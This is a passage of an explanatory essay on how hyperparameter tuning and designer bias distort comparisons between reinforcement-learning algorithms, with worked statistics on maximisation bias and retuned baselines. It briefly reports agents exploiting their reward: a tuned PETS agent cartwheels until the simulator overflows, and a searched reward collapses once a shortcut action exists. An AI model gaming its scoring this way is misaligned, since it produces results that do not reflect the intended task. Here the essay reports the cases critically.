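# Designer bias in reinforcement-learning evaluation: what hyperparameter tuning over a full lifetime does to comparisons between algorithms

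## What is lifetime tuning, and where does the designer come in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which in research is usually another program, such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot. At each time step, the agent observes something of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a number called the reward. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to learn from the rewards alone. Its task is to find a policy, a way of choosing actions, that brings in as much reward as possible over time.

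Before running an agent, researchers have to choose values for many hyperparameters, the settings that the agent does not learn for itself. They usually try many combinations in the test environment, running each for the whole length of the test, and keep the best one. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues named this practice lifetime tuning in *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) and called it incompatible with research on agents that never stop learning. An older worry is that the people who do the tuning know their own algorithm far better than the ones they compare it with.

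### Returns, learning curves and seeds

An agent's return is the reward it collects over a stretch of time, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments in the field, starts with a small maze. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.99. The shortest route takes 15 steps, which gives a return of about 0.86. An agent that wanders for 200 steps gets about 0.13.

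A learning curve plots the return against the number of steps the agent has run. To compare two agents, researchers usually reduce each curve to one number, such as the average return over the whole run or over the last tenth. These averages can rank the agents differently, because the first favours an agent that learns fast, while the second depends only on the returns near the end of the run.

One algorithm also gives many different curves. A neural network starts from random weights, the agent makes some of its moves at random, and the environment may include chance events. In a simulation, a generator produces all this randomness from a starting number called the seed, so running the same algorithm with a new seed produces a new agent with a new history. Patterson and colleagues compare the algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each agent to one animal. When they ran one algorithm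 1,000 times on Mountain Car, a classic task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, most agents finished with a return near −450 and some near −250. The mean was about −425, but hardly any agents finished near it.

### One agent and its hyperparameters

The algorithm in that test was DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind introduced in 2013. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the return that will follow each available action, and it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores past experience in a replay buffer, draws random batches from it, and moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action. An older copy of the network, updated periodically, estimates that value so that the target does not shift at every step.

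DQN needs a short list of actions, such as left, right and stay. Soft Actor-Critic, or SAC, handles actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a robot's joint. It trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate how good they are. It also adds a bonus for choosing somewhat randomly, so that the agent keeps exploring.

A hyperparameter is a number or option that someone fixes before the agent starts to learn. DQN is among the simplest of the deep reinforcement-learning agents, and yet Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the argument against lifetime tuning, count more than 14 hyperparameters in it. For a simple game of catching falling balls they varied these seven:

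| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each change to the network's weights | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 |
| Batch size | Number of stored experiences behind each change | 1, 4, 32, 256 |
| Buffer size | Number of past experiences the agent keeps | 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 |
| Initial buffer fill | Experience gathered before learning starts | one batch, 1,000 |
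| Exploration rate | Share of actions taken at random | 0.01, 0.1 |
| Adam's β₂ | How slowly the optimiser, Adam, forgets the size of earlier gradients | 0.9, 0.999 |
| Adam's ε | A constant that limits very large steps | 0.00000001, 0.1 |

A setting assigns a value to every hyperparameter. The values in the table combine into 960 settings. A full search with ten seeds per setting would take 9,600 runs, and it would still not vary half of DQN's hyperparameters.

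These choices change how the agent learns. With a low learning rate and a large buffer, DQN changes slowly and averages out noise, while a high learning rate lets it pick up new patterns quickly but may destroy what it has already learned. Mesbahi and colleagues say that the hyperparameters let the designer select, ahead of time, which algorithm to use for a task. That seems right, and it means that two papers can report results "for DQN" while describing agents that behave quite differently.

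### The usual loop

In a typical experiment, researchers first fix the total number of steps each agent will run, called its lifetime. They pick a hyperparameter setting, run the agent for that lifetime and record its performance. Then they change the setting, or the algorithm itself, and run it again. Mesbahi and colleagues (2024) describe this cycle as continuing until performance stops improving or the designer is happy. The researchers then report the best result.

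Researchers have used a collection of old Atari console games as a standard test for over a decade. A common lifetime is 200 million frames per game, which is between five and six weeks of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Mesbahi and colleagues point out that designers try each candidate setting for 200 million frames and then report results on 200 million frames. Testing ten candidates with a single seed each takes more than a year of play on one game, and none of that play appears on the published learning curve. In a master's thesis, *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hakhverdyan (2024) finds that in most work on agents that learn as they act, researchers likewise tune in a separate phase and don't count the interaction it uses.

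After finding the best setting, some researchers run it again with new seeds and report only the new runs. This is better practice, but it is still lifetime tuning, because the environment and the length of the run have not changed.

Researchers running this loop also have to decide whether to tune for each environment separately or for all of them together. In per-environment tuning, they repeat the search in each environment and report each algorithm's results with the best setting found there. The alternative is to choose one setting for the whole test set. *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) bases a benchmark on this approach.

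### Why there is no test set

Researchers from other parts of machine learning will find this loop odd. In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers, students learn early to divide the data into training, validation and test sets. Suppose a researcher wants to choose a penalty on large weights from the values 0, 0.1 and 0.5. She trains a model with each value on the training set and finds that 0.1 does best on the validation set. She then trains a model with that value on both sets combined. She uses the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the model will do on examples that played no part in building it.

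*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* says the field regards choosing hyperparameters on the test data as "a cardinal sin", notes evidence that people do it anyway, and considers how much harm it does. The harm looks large in at least one neighbouring field. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2025) studied classifiers that learn new categories in sequence. They tuned each method on one run of tasks and evaluated it on a second run, built the same way from different data. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods fell short of their published results. The size of that shortfall does not carry over to reinforcement-learning agents, but reinforcement-learning researchers have much the same habit of tuning and evaluating a method on the same tasks.

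Reinforcement learning has no such division by default, mainly because an agent generates its data by acting. In supervised learning, the dataset exists before training, so the designer can hold out part of it. An agent's later data depends on what it learned earlier, and a different hyperparameter setting would have led to different data, so there is no fixed dataset to split.

A test set measures a finished model, but in the kind of reinforcement learning at issue here, researchers score the learning itself, by the reward the agent collects while it learns. As Patterson and colleagues describe the difficulty, a learning algorithm's performance becomes visible only in deployment, which is also the test. Some researchers pause at intervals to freeze the policy and score it separately, but by then the hyperparameter setting has governed all the learning that produced the policy, in the same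 environment.

New seeds act as a test set in one respect, because the chance events in the new runs played no part in the choice of hyperparameters. But the environment is the same one used for tuning. If the rules of a game change after five million steps, a designer who has watched every candidate run for ten million has already picked one that copes with the change. To keep more than the chance events unseen, an experimenter has to deliberately reserve whole environments or the later part of the agent's life.

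### Learning without end

None of this matters much if the aim is to master one simulated game, because the designer can rerun the game as often as the computing budget allows. It matters more in continual reinforcement learning, the problem of learning without end in a world that may keep changing. Mesbahi and colleagues give heating and ventilating buildings, cooling data centres and treating water as examples. A controller in a water treatment plant may run for months, through changing seasons and unforeseen faults. Its run will stop one day, but the end date is unknown to both the agent and its designer, so neither can plan around it. The designer also can't run the plant's next year 960 times to find the best learning rate.

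Most systems in use today avoid the problem by not learning once they are deployed. In *Position*, a paper about reinforcement learning after deployment, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call the usual arrangement "train-then-fix", in which engineers train the agent, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance drops. They argue that an agent that cannot behave optimally but still receives a reward signal should keep adapting. They are arguing for how systems should work, and the demand for such agents is still partly a forecast.

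Neural networks may gradually lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, over long training runs. Short runs can miss this problem. A network that learned its first task in an hour may hardly improve on its tenth. Researchers have proposed mitigations, which are changes to a standard agent meant to preserve its plasticity. Some occasionally reset part of the network to random values, some penalise weights that grow large or drift far from their starting values, and layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network. To test a mitigation, researchers compare it with a baseline, the older or simpler algorithm without the change, and someone has to choose the hyperparameters for both.

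### Two ways for the designer to get in

The designer can affect that comparison through uneven knowledge and effort, or through access to the whole test.

Patterson and colleagues call the first of these designer bias, under a heading that includes the phrase "designer's curse". The inventors of an algorithm have spent months working with it. They know which hyperparameters matter and roughly which values work well, and they have dropped the environments where it did badly. The baseline may get an afternoon's work and the default values from somebody's public code. Designer bias is the effect of such differences on a comparison, especially in favour of the researchers' own algorithm, even if no one intends it.

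In lifetime tuning, the designer chooses a hyperparameter setting after seeing how every candidate performs over the full lifetime, in the same environment that produces the reported result. The 2024 paper by Mesbahi and colleagues described the practice and mentioned a "lifetime-tuned agent" in passing, and the 2025 version used the term in its title. Martha White and Adam White of the University of Alberta co-wrote both versions and the guide by Patterson and colleagues, so much of this vocabulary comes from one circle of researchers.

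Lifetime tuning and designer bias often occur together, but either can occur alone. A team might do lifetime tuning with little designer bias by tuning a new algorithm and its baseline over the full lifetime, with the same number of settings, the same seeds and the same care. Another team might tune its own algorithm on only the first hundredth of the run and leave the baseline at its defaults, which is designer bias without lifetime tuning.

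Critics of current practice say these habits have three effects. The first is inflated scores, because the highest of many noisy averages tends to lie above the true value, an error statisticians call maximisation bias. The second is false leads, where uneven tuning can let a new algorithm beat a baseline that would have caught up with the same attention. The third is hidden differences. Mesbahi and colleagues report from their experiments that when every algorithm is tuned thoroughly over its whole lifetime, algorithms that would otherwise behave very differently may all look equally good. Since false leads make the gap between two algorithms look too wide and hidden differences make it look too narrow, a remedy for one may not help with the other.

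## How does picking the best setting inflate a score, and do fresh seeds cure it?

A tuned score can be inflated even if the researcher makes no mistakes. A setting can have the highest average because it is good or because its seeds were lucky, and choosing the highest average selects for both.

Patterson and colleagues give the argument in one line. Write h for a setting, E[G | h] for its true average return, and Ḡ(h) for the average over the few runs the researcher made. She wants the true average of the best setting, max E[G | h], but she reports the highest observed average, max Ḡ(h). Now take any single setting. Whatever happens in the runs, the highest observed average is at least as high as that setting's own observed average, so its expected value is at least as high too. This holds for every setting, including the truly best one:

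E[max Ḡ(h)] ≥ max E[Ḡ(h)] = max E[G | h]

The two sides are equal only if the truly best setting scores highest every time. Otherwise the left side is larger, and the difference is the maximisation bias.

### A constructed example

Picking the best setting inflates a score even when all the settings are equally good. In an invented example, every setting truly scores 100, and single runs follow a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. An average over 3 seeds then has a standard deviation of 20/√3, or about 11.5. The highest of 10 such averages is, on average, 1.54 of these smaller standard deviations above 100. With 100 settings the gap grows to 2.51 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it grows to 3.24.

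| Settings tried | Expected best score, 3 seeds each | Expected best score, 30 seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 118 | 106 |
| 100 | 129 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 137 | 112 |

The correct score in every cell is 100. Most of the inflation comes early, with ten settings enough to add 18 points, while going from 100 settings to 1,000 adds only another 8. Extra seeds reduce the inflation slowly, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds. Ten times as many runs cut the inflation for 100 settings from 29 points to 9.

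An algorithm with more hyperparameters gains more from noise because it has more settings to try. With three values for each hyperparameter, an algorithm with two has 9 settings and one with four has 81. In the invented case, their reported scores would be about 117 and 128, an 11-point gap between agents that perform identically. Patterson and colleagues point out that inflating a new algorithm's score misleads readers, while inflating the baseline's score sets the bar too high and may lead researchers to discard useful ideas. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the bias for DQN by resampling real runs. With ten or fewer seeds, the bias was several times larger when hyperparameters were tuned separately for each environment than when all environments shared one setting.

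The noise in the invented example is plausible. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes 20 seeds on each of eight environments. Its 95% confidence interval reached about 40% of the mean to either side with 3 seeds, and about 22% with 5 seeds. For the example, the usual small-sample formula gives about 50% and 25%.

The assumption that all settings are equally good is less realistic. If one setting truly scored 160 and the other 99 scored 100, the search would pick the good one almost every time and the bias would nearly vanish. The bias therefore depends on how many settings are close to the best. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied this in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, for agents that learn only from recorded data. Across all the settings they tried, the choice of setting caused more variation than the seed in 92%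 of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the top quarter of settings, however, the two caused about equal variation. So a search can easily rule out the bad settings, but its choice among the good ones may be largely due to chance.

### Luck and fit

The inflation in a tuned score has two parts. The first is luck, which is the reported score minus the chosen setting's true average in the same environment over the same number of steps. The second is fit, which is that true average minus what the same setting would achieve in another environment or over a longer run. The setting really does perform better in the original conditions, because the designer chose it for them.

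Rerunning the chosen setting on fresh seeds removes the luck, so the new average is an unbiased estimate of that setting's performance in that environment. In the invented case, the new average would be near 100 however many settings the researcher had tried. Patterson and colleagues call this the two-stage approach and consider it much better than reporting the winning average.

They also describe two weaknesses. The researcher discards all the runs from the first stage, which wastes computation, and the second stage hides how uncertain her choice of setting was. Suppose she gives each setting 10 runs and then gives the winner 100. The confidence interval around the winner's average will be narrow, but it doesn't account for the chance that a better setting lost in the first stage through bad luck. As an estimate of the best the algorithm can do, the two-stage result will tend to be too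 low, with too narrow an interval.

Their remedy is to repeat the choice of setting many times. Repeating whole searches would take too much computation, so they resample the existing runs. For each setting, they draw as many runs as it originally had, with replacement, and average them. They then record the highest average across settings. Repeating this gives a spread for the tuned score. As they describe it, though, every round still contributes a maximum. By the inequality above, the average of those maxima can't be lower than the highest average in the original runs, so the method shows how uncertain the tuned score is but doesn't remove the upward bias.

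Omi and colleagues average the scores of the top quarter of settings for each algorithm and dataset, instead of taking the single highest score. The resulting ranking of algorithms agreed well with a ranking from separately seeded runs. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.94 on one summary measure and 0.83 on another. The average measures how well an algorithm does with a good setting, which is slightly different from how well it does with the best one and arguably closer to what a user wants to know.

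### What happens when the seeds change

The fullest study of tuning seeds in reinforcement learning is *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023). It first varied one hyperparameter at a time, with five seeds for each value. The agents were DQN, SAC and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a popular method that limits how far the policy can move in one update). The environments were two classic control tasks (Pendulum and Acrobot), two small grid worlds, and three simulated walking bodies from the Brax collection.

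Almost every hyperparameter mattered. The worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. Performance averaged over seeds changed smoothly from one value to the next, which ought to make tuning easy, but results on individual seeds were much less orderly. Some runs of a mediocre setting beat the best runs of a setting that was better on average, so someone tuning on one seed could easily pick the worse setting.

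They then tuned the hyperparameters with three automatic methods. Random search draws settings at random. DEHB combines good settings into new ones and tries most of them on short runs first. PB2 trains a group of agents side by side, replaces the worst with copies of the best, and can change hyperparameters in the middle of a run. For PPO on Acrobot, the three methods chose quite different settings. The learning rate was 0.000001 under random search and 0.00005 under DEHB, while PB2 started at 0.005 and later dropped to 0.000003. The bonus for random behaviour ranged from 0.01 to 0.42. This comparison varied the search method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the seeds, but it shows that "the best setting" can refer to very different hyperparameter values.

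To measure that effect, Eimer and colleagues tuned on 1, 3, 5 or 10 seeds and tested the best settings on separate seeds. One task was Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-part arm and a lower score is better. Random search behaved there much as the theory predicts. With one tuning seed, the score went from 78 in tuning to 137 in testing. With three seeds it went from 88 to 99, and with ten there was no gap.

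The DEHB results are harder to explain. When DEHB tuned on five seeds, the settings it chose scored 79 on those seeds and 465 on the test seeds, where 500 means the arm never got up. A setting that succeeds on only one seed in ten would succeed on all five tuning seeds about once in 100,000 attempts, and the search tried far fewer settings than that. Luck in choosing the settings is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap alone. Something else probably differed between the tuning and test runs, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

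The larger tests used PPO on Brax and IDAAC, a relative of PPO, on Procgen, a set of video games. Each search had a budget equal to 16 or 64 full training runs. Eimer and colleagues repeated every search three times, with five tuning seeds, and tested the winning settings on ten new seeds. Higher scores are better here, and the last column gives the score with the original researchers' hand-picked settings.

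| Task | Search method and budget | Tuning seeds | Test seeds | Hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (Brax) | Random search, 64 runs | 6,344 | 669 | 3,448 |
| Ant (Brax) | Random search, 16 runs | 2,515 | 5,165 | 3,448 |
| Ant (Brax) | DEHB, 64 runs | 7,170 | 4,696 | 3,448 |
| Halfcheetah (Brax) | Random search, 64 runs | 7,891 | 950 | 6,904 |
| Halfcheetah (Brax) | DEHB, 64 runs | 8,202 | 8,039 | 6,904 |
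| Humanoid (Brax) | DEHB, 64 runs | 4,338 | 5,205 | 3,235 |
| Bigfish (Procgen) | PB2, 16 runs | 26.1 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Bigfish (Procgen) | DEHB, 16 runs | 7.3 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

On Bigfish, PB2's tuning score was nearly four times the hand-tuned result, but on new seeds the same settings scored half the hand-tuned result. Random search on Ant shows a similar reversal, and there the larger budget led to the worse test score.

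However, the test score was higher than the tuning score in 13 of the 39 comparisons on Brax and Procgen. Maximisation bias is a tendency over many repetitions, and averages over three searches per entry are still noisy. The table is good evidence that tuning scores are unreliable, but weaker evidence of how much they are inflated on average.

Eimer and colleagues recommend a procedure based on these results. Researchers should first separate training and test conditions, including the seeds and, where possible, variations of the environment. They should then fix the range of hyperparameter values, the search method, its budget and the score it optimises. They should run the search on several tuning seeds and report results only from separate test seeds. Baselines should go through the same procedure with the same budget, and the paper should list all the seeds.

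Their checklist sets a minimum of five tuning seeds, although in their own experiment on Acrobot and Pendulum, using more than three generally made the test scores worse. They suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the hyperparameter search harder. Whatever the reason, the advice to use separate seeds for tuning and testing seems better supported than the advice to use at least five for tuning.

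Some papers now use separate seeds for tuning and evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tuned every method, baselines included, on 4 seeds and reported results from 10 new ones. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) numbered its tuning seeds from 100,000 to keep them separate from its evaluation seeds. These two examples don't show how common the practice is.

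### Wrong numbers and wrong choices

Since 2023, the largest measurements have come from supervised learning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) distinguishes meta-overfitting from overtuning. Meta-overfitting occurs when the chosen setting's validation score differs from its true performance. Overtuning occurs when the search drops a setting it had already found for one that has a better validation score but performs worse in truth. Overtuning requires a gap between validation score and true performance, but a gap doesn't always lead to overtuning, because the chosen setting's score can be inflated even when it is the right choice.

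A reanalysis of published records of many tuning runs excluded the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had hardly improved anything. Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning, while in about 10% the final choice was truly worse than the default or the first setting tried. Fresh seeds or fresh data would reveal the poor performance in those cases, but they wouldn't recover the better setting.

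*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* reports more reassuring results about rankings. It tested 36,000 models in 40 combinations of network and dataset, with 30 randomly drawn settings per search. Choosing settings on the test data raised the score every time, but usually only slightly. The gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points on one standard image dataset, and the largest gain anywhere was 2.8 points. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Only 2 of the 40 changed rank when every model had this advantage, but 18 overtook a competitor when the advantage was given to one model at a time.

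That result probably carries over to reinforcement learning only in part. Every model in those experiments got the same 30 tries, and equal inflation preserves a ranking. If one algorithm gets 9 settings and another gets 81, the inflation is no longer equal and can change the ranking. Reinforcement-learning scores also tend to vary more from seed to seed.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, November 2026) measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Metoyer ran two searches for a set of twelve numbers that define an extra reward, given to a PPO agent for events such as picking up an object. The statistics of choosing among such sets are the same as for ordinary hyperparameter settings. One search drew 120 candidates at random. The other tried 120 using CMA-ES, which draws each new batch near the best of the earlier ones. Each candidate ran on two grid-world tasks with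 3 seeds per task, and its score was the average success rate over the whole of training. Metoyer then reran the top three from each search on 10 fresh seeds per task.

| Search | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

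All three CMA-ES finalists fell and all three random finalists rose, which reversed the order of the two winners. Metoyer reads the fall as a winner's curse, another name for this kind of bias. A plausible reason for the difference is that CMA-ES concentrates its later candidates in a small region, so picking the top score means picking the luckiest of many nearly equal candidates. The rise of the random finalists was the opposite of what was expected and may be chance, since there were only three.

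The rerun scores also determined the final winner from each group of three, so the "fresh" scores in the table have a slight selection bias too. Metoyer therefore used a third set of 20 seeds for the final evaluation. It showed no statistically significant advantage for the CMA-ES winner on the two tasks used in the search, although the first stage had shown a clear lead.

### A high score that survives a rerun

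Rerunning with new seeds doesn't remove the advantage a setting gets from fitting the environment and the length of the run, because new seeds change neither. An extreme case comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict what its actions will do and plans with those predictions. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) studied an agent called PETS, which trains a group of neural networks to predict the next state, uses them to simulate many possible sequences of actions, and acts on the most promising one. They used several automatic methods to tune the hyperparameters for training the networks separately from those for planning. The searches aimed for the highest average return over the three most recent trials, and the team compared the results with settings that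 a human expert had tuned.

One of the tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body that earns reward for moving forward quickly. Most successful agents run. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an article about the work, describes how the tuned agent learned to turn its stumbles into cartwheels and chained them together, building up so much speed that the simulator, MuJoCo, became numerically unstable. The overflow occurred when the chosen settings were evaluated over five seeds, after the search had ended, so the high score did not come from one lucky run. The tuned PETS did outscore the expert's version by a wide margin in that simulator, though no physical robot could be expected to move like that.

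Lambert and colleagues take this partly as good news, because it shows that existing agents can do far more than their published scores suggest. They also say that reliance on one simulator has left progress in the field "vulnerable to being gamed", and call for new test tasks. Both readings are fair. The agent did what it was rewarded for, and the search optimised the score it was given. It would be a mistake to treat that score as a measure of how well the agent controls a body.

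Metoyer's experiment tested the same reward on new seeds and in a changed environment. On 20 new seeds in one of the original tasks, the reward found by CMA-ES still worked well, with an average success rate of 0.83. When Metoyer gave the agent one additional action, which collected the extra reward without any useful work, the success rate fell to 0.14. The search couldn't select against this weakness because it couldn't appear in the search's test environment. However, on a third task that played no part in the search, the same reward did better than the plain task reward.

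Settings can also overfit to the length of a run. Lambert and colleagues report that the ranking of settings after a short run often had a weak or even negative correlation with the ranking after a longer one. For the planning hyperparameters on Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, the correlations between different run lengths ranged from 0.67 (over 18 settings) to −0.66 (over 6). With only 6 settings, the negative value could easily be due to chance. Hyperparameter schedules, which change the values during a run, were even more fragile. Zhang and colleagues found that good schedules failed to transfer to other environments, and sometimes even to a new run in the same environment.

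## How much of a new method's lead comes from tuning it harder than its rivals?

Testing a chosen hyperparameter setting on fresh seeds measures how well it performs, but doesn't show whether a more thorough search would have found a better one. This matters most when comparing two algorithms, because if one was tuned more than the other, the gap between them partly reflects the extra tuning. In several well-documented cases, much of the published lead disappeared when other researchers later improved the baseline or compared all the methods under the same conditions.

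### The designer's curse

Patterson and colleagues attribute designer bias as much to what inventors know about their own algorithm as to the effort they put into tuning it. They treat the bias as permanent, because inventors can't unlearn what they know, and ask researchers to compensate for it in the experiment. Their main advice is to put extra work into the baseline, even at the risk of giving it a small advantage, because that makes overclaiming less likely.

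A fair experiment arguably takes far more time on the old algorithm than on the new one. Suppose a team claims that an old algorithm fails at some task and that its new one succeeds. A single working setting is enough to show that the new one succeeds, but to show that the old one fails, the team has to rule out every reasonable setting, since a different learning rate might have worked. Inventors tend to spend more of their time on the new algorithm instead.

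Patterson and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined new algorithm, DeepQ, tested on Lunar Lander, a small game about landing a spacecraft. DeepQ looks much better than a freely available DQN whose default settings came from another environment. Once they retune DQN for Lunar Lander, it improves so much that DeepQ no longer looks like a breakthrough.

Patterson and colleagues suggest avoiding some of this work by testing a baseline in an environment where its inventors showed that it does well, with the settings they used there. Those inventors presumably tuned it hard, so their designer bias now helps the baseline. The settings have to be used in the environment they were chosen for, though. SAC with its HalfCheetah settings will probably do badly on Mountain Car, so a team that moves it there has to retune it and can't be sure of doing that well. A team that invents a new environment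 has to retune every baseline it uses.

Equal tuning effort is hard to define, but Patterson and colleagues ask for at least the same number of settings for each algorithm. In their example, an algorithm with one hyperparameter gets six values of it, while an algorithm with two gets three values of one and two of the other, which also makes six settings. With an automatic search, the equivalent is the same number of rounds, steps and seeds.

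Testing the same number of settings for each algorithm stops maximisation bias from favouring whichever has more to try, but it doesn't equalise much else. Six settings cover one hyperparameter fairly well but two only thinly. An algorithm's inventor will also pick her six from a range she already knows to be good, while someone new to the algorithm may miss that range. Patterson and colleagues admit that no exact procedure makes a comparison perfectly fair.

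Using the same hyperparameter values for both agents can also mislead. Researchers often remove one component from an agent to measure its contribution, but leave the remaining hyperparameters unchanged. Those values may suit only the complete agent, so part of the drop in performance can come from poorly tuned hyperparameters. When a proper search would require too much computation, Patterson and colleagues suggest openly handicapping the new algorithm, for instance with a smaller network. If it still wins, its advantage under fairer conditions should be at least as large.

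### Soft Actor-Critic against an older rival

Patterson and colleagues tested their advice on a well-known result, the comparison of SAC with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) on HalfCheetah. DDPG is an older method with a similar design, but it explores by adding noise to the chosen action. SAC clearly beat DDPG in the 2018 paper that introduced SAC.

They first ran SAC as the 2018 paper described it, but with 30 seeds instead of the original five. The average return was lower than the published one. They then found that the original code began with 10,000 random steps, which the paper had not mentioned. When they added those steps, the average closely matched the published curve, although the runs varied more.

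The DDPG baseline also had problems. The library that probably supplied it seems to contain a bug that can make the agent treat a time limit as a real ending and value everything after it at zero. Patterson and colleagues couldn't establish whether the bug affected the original experiment. They replaced DDPG's settings with tuned settings from a public collection of baselines and used a simpler kind of noise for exploration. With these changes, and with neither agent using the random opening phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The opening phase improved both agents.

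So a good deal of the published gap on HalfCheetah came from incidental differences between the two teams' code and settings. Not all of this was necessarily neglect, since SAC's inventors probably didn't know the benefits of the simpler noise, which became public only in the year SAC appeared. Patterson and colleagues reran only one environment, so their result doesn't show how SAC compares with a well-tuned DDPG elsewhere.

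### Rainbow with two hours of play

*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe, an agent designed to learn Atari games from far fewer than 200 million frames. SimPLe learns a model of the game that predicts the next screen and reward from the last four screens and the agent's action. It trains with PPO inside this model and periodically returns to the real game to collect more data. The test allowed 100,000 real steps, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 games.

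The baseline was Rainbow, a version of DQN with several later improvements. On more than half the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to reach SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as many. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow, but to perform best at one million steps, ten times the length of the test.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had reason to expect a different result, because an agent with a replay buffer can train on its past experience repeatedly. This is much like SimPLe's practice in its simulated game, except that the stored experience is real. Standard Rainbow makes little use of its buffer. It starts learning only after 20,000 steps, a fifth of this test, and then updates its network only once every four steps.

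Van Hasselt and colleagues changed three hyperparameters. Rainbow now started learning after 1,600 steps and updated at every step, which raised the number of updates over 100,000 steps from about 20,000 to about 98,000. Each of its learning targets also included rewards from 20 steps instead of 3. The retuned agent matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% above it at 100,000. It did better than SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues said they had not tuned it exhaustively and expected further tuning to help.

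A year later, Kielak (2020) made the same argument more bluntly in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*. By his count, SimPLe's practice in simulation gave it the equivalent of 31.5 updates per real step, compared with 0.25 for standard Rainbow. He raised Rainbow to eight updates per step, shortened its period of heavy exploration, and refreshed the older copy of its network more often. The table gives scores after 100,000 steps on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The medians are Kielak's, and the means are calculated from his scores for individual games.

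| Agent | Median of 26 games | Mean of 26 games |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow as tuned for SimPLe's debut | 2% | 11% |
| SimPLe | 10% | 37% |
| Rainbow as retuned by Kielak | 20% | 29% |

Retuning multiplied Rainbow's median score by nine, and the retuned Rainbow and SimPLe each won 13 games. SimPLe keeps the higher mean because it did very well on a few games, including Boxing and Crazy Climber, where it scored nearly twice as high as a human. Kielak concluded that most recent gains in learning from little data came from extra updates alone. His table supports only the weaker claim that extra updates are enough to match SimPLe. Still, the retuned Rainbow finished within 24 hours, while full training of SimPLe took more than three weeks.

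Kielak found a similar pattern for Episodic Backward Update, a variant of DQN that replays whole episodes from end to beginning. It had beaten standard DQN on 20 of 25 games, but it beat a DQN that updated at every step on only 14.

The retuned baselines also deserve some suspicion. Kielak chose eight updates because that number gave the best results, so his score may have some maximisation bias. He and van Hasselt's team each compared a retuned agent with SimPLe's published scores without retuning SimPLe, which also had room to improve. Kaiser and colleagues later raised SimPLe's scores and pointed out, in a revised version of their paper, that van Hasselt's team had used those from the first draft. With the improved scores, they counted 13 games for SimPLe and 13 for each retuned Rainbow and described the results as on a par, which removed both SimPLe's original lead and Rainbow's 17-to-9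 win.

The short test stayed in use as Atari 100k. Patterson and colleagues note that shortening Atari runs greatly changes how algorithms rank, and they think it is still unclear whether Atari 100k simply favors agents that learn more aggressively.

### Exploration bonuses beyond one game

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to complete a long series of moves before scoring anything. Most agents explore with ε-greedy, an old rule that usually picks the action that looks best and otherwise picks one at random. Random moves rarely produce the whole series, so these agents learn almost nothing. Researchers therefore invented exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent learns from the game's reward plus β times the bonus, where β is a hyperparameter.

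Inventors of exploration bonuses often claimed records on Montezuma's Revenge, but they used different underlying agents and lengths of training. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* by attaching each bonus to the same Rainbow agent and training it for 200 million frames with five seeds. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge alone. The bonuses included the pseudo-count, which estimates how rarely the agent has seen similar screens, and two newer ones that use prediction errors as a sign of novelty.

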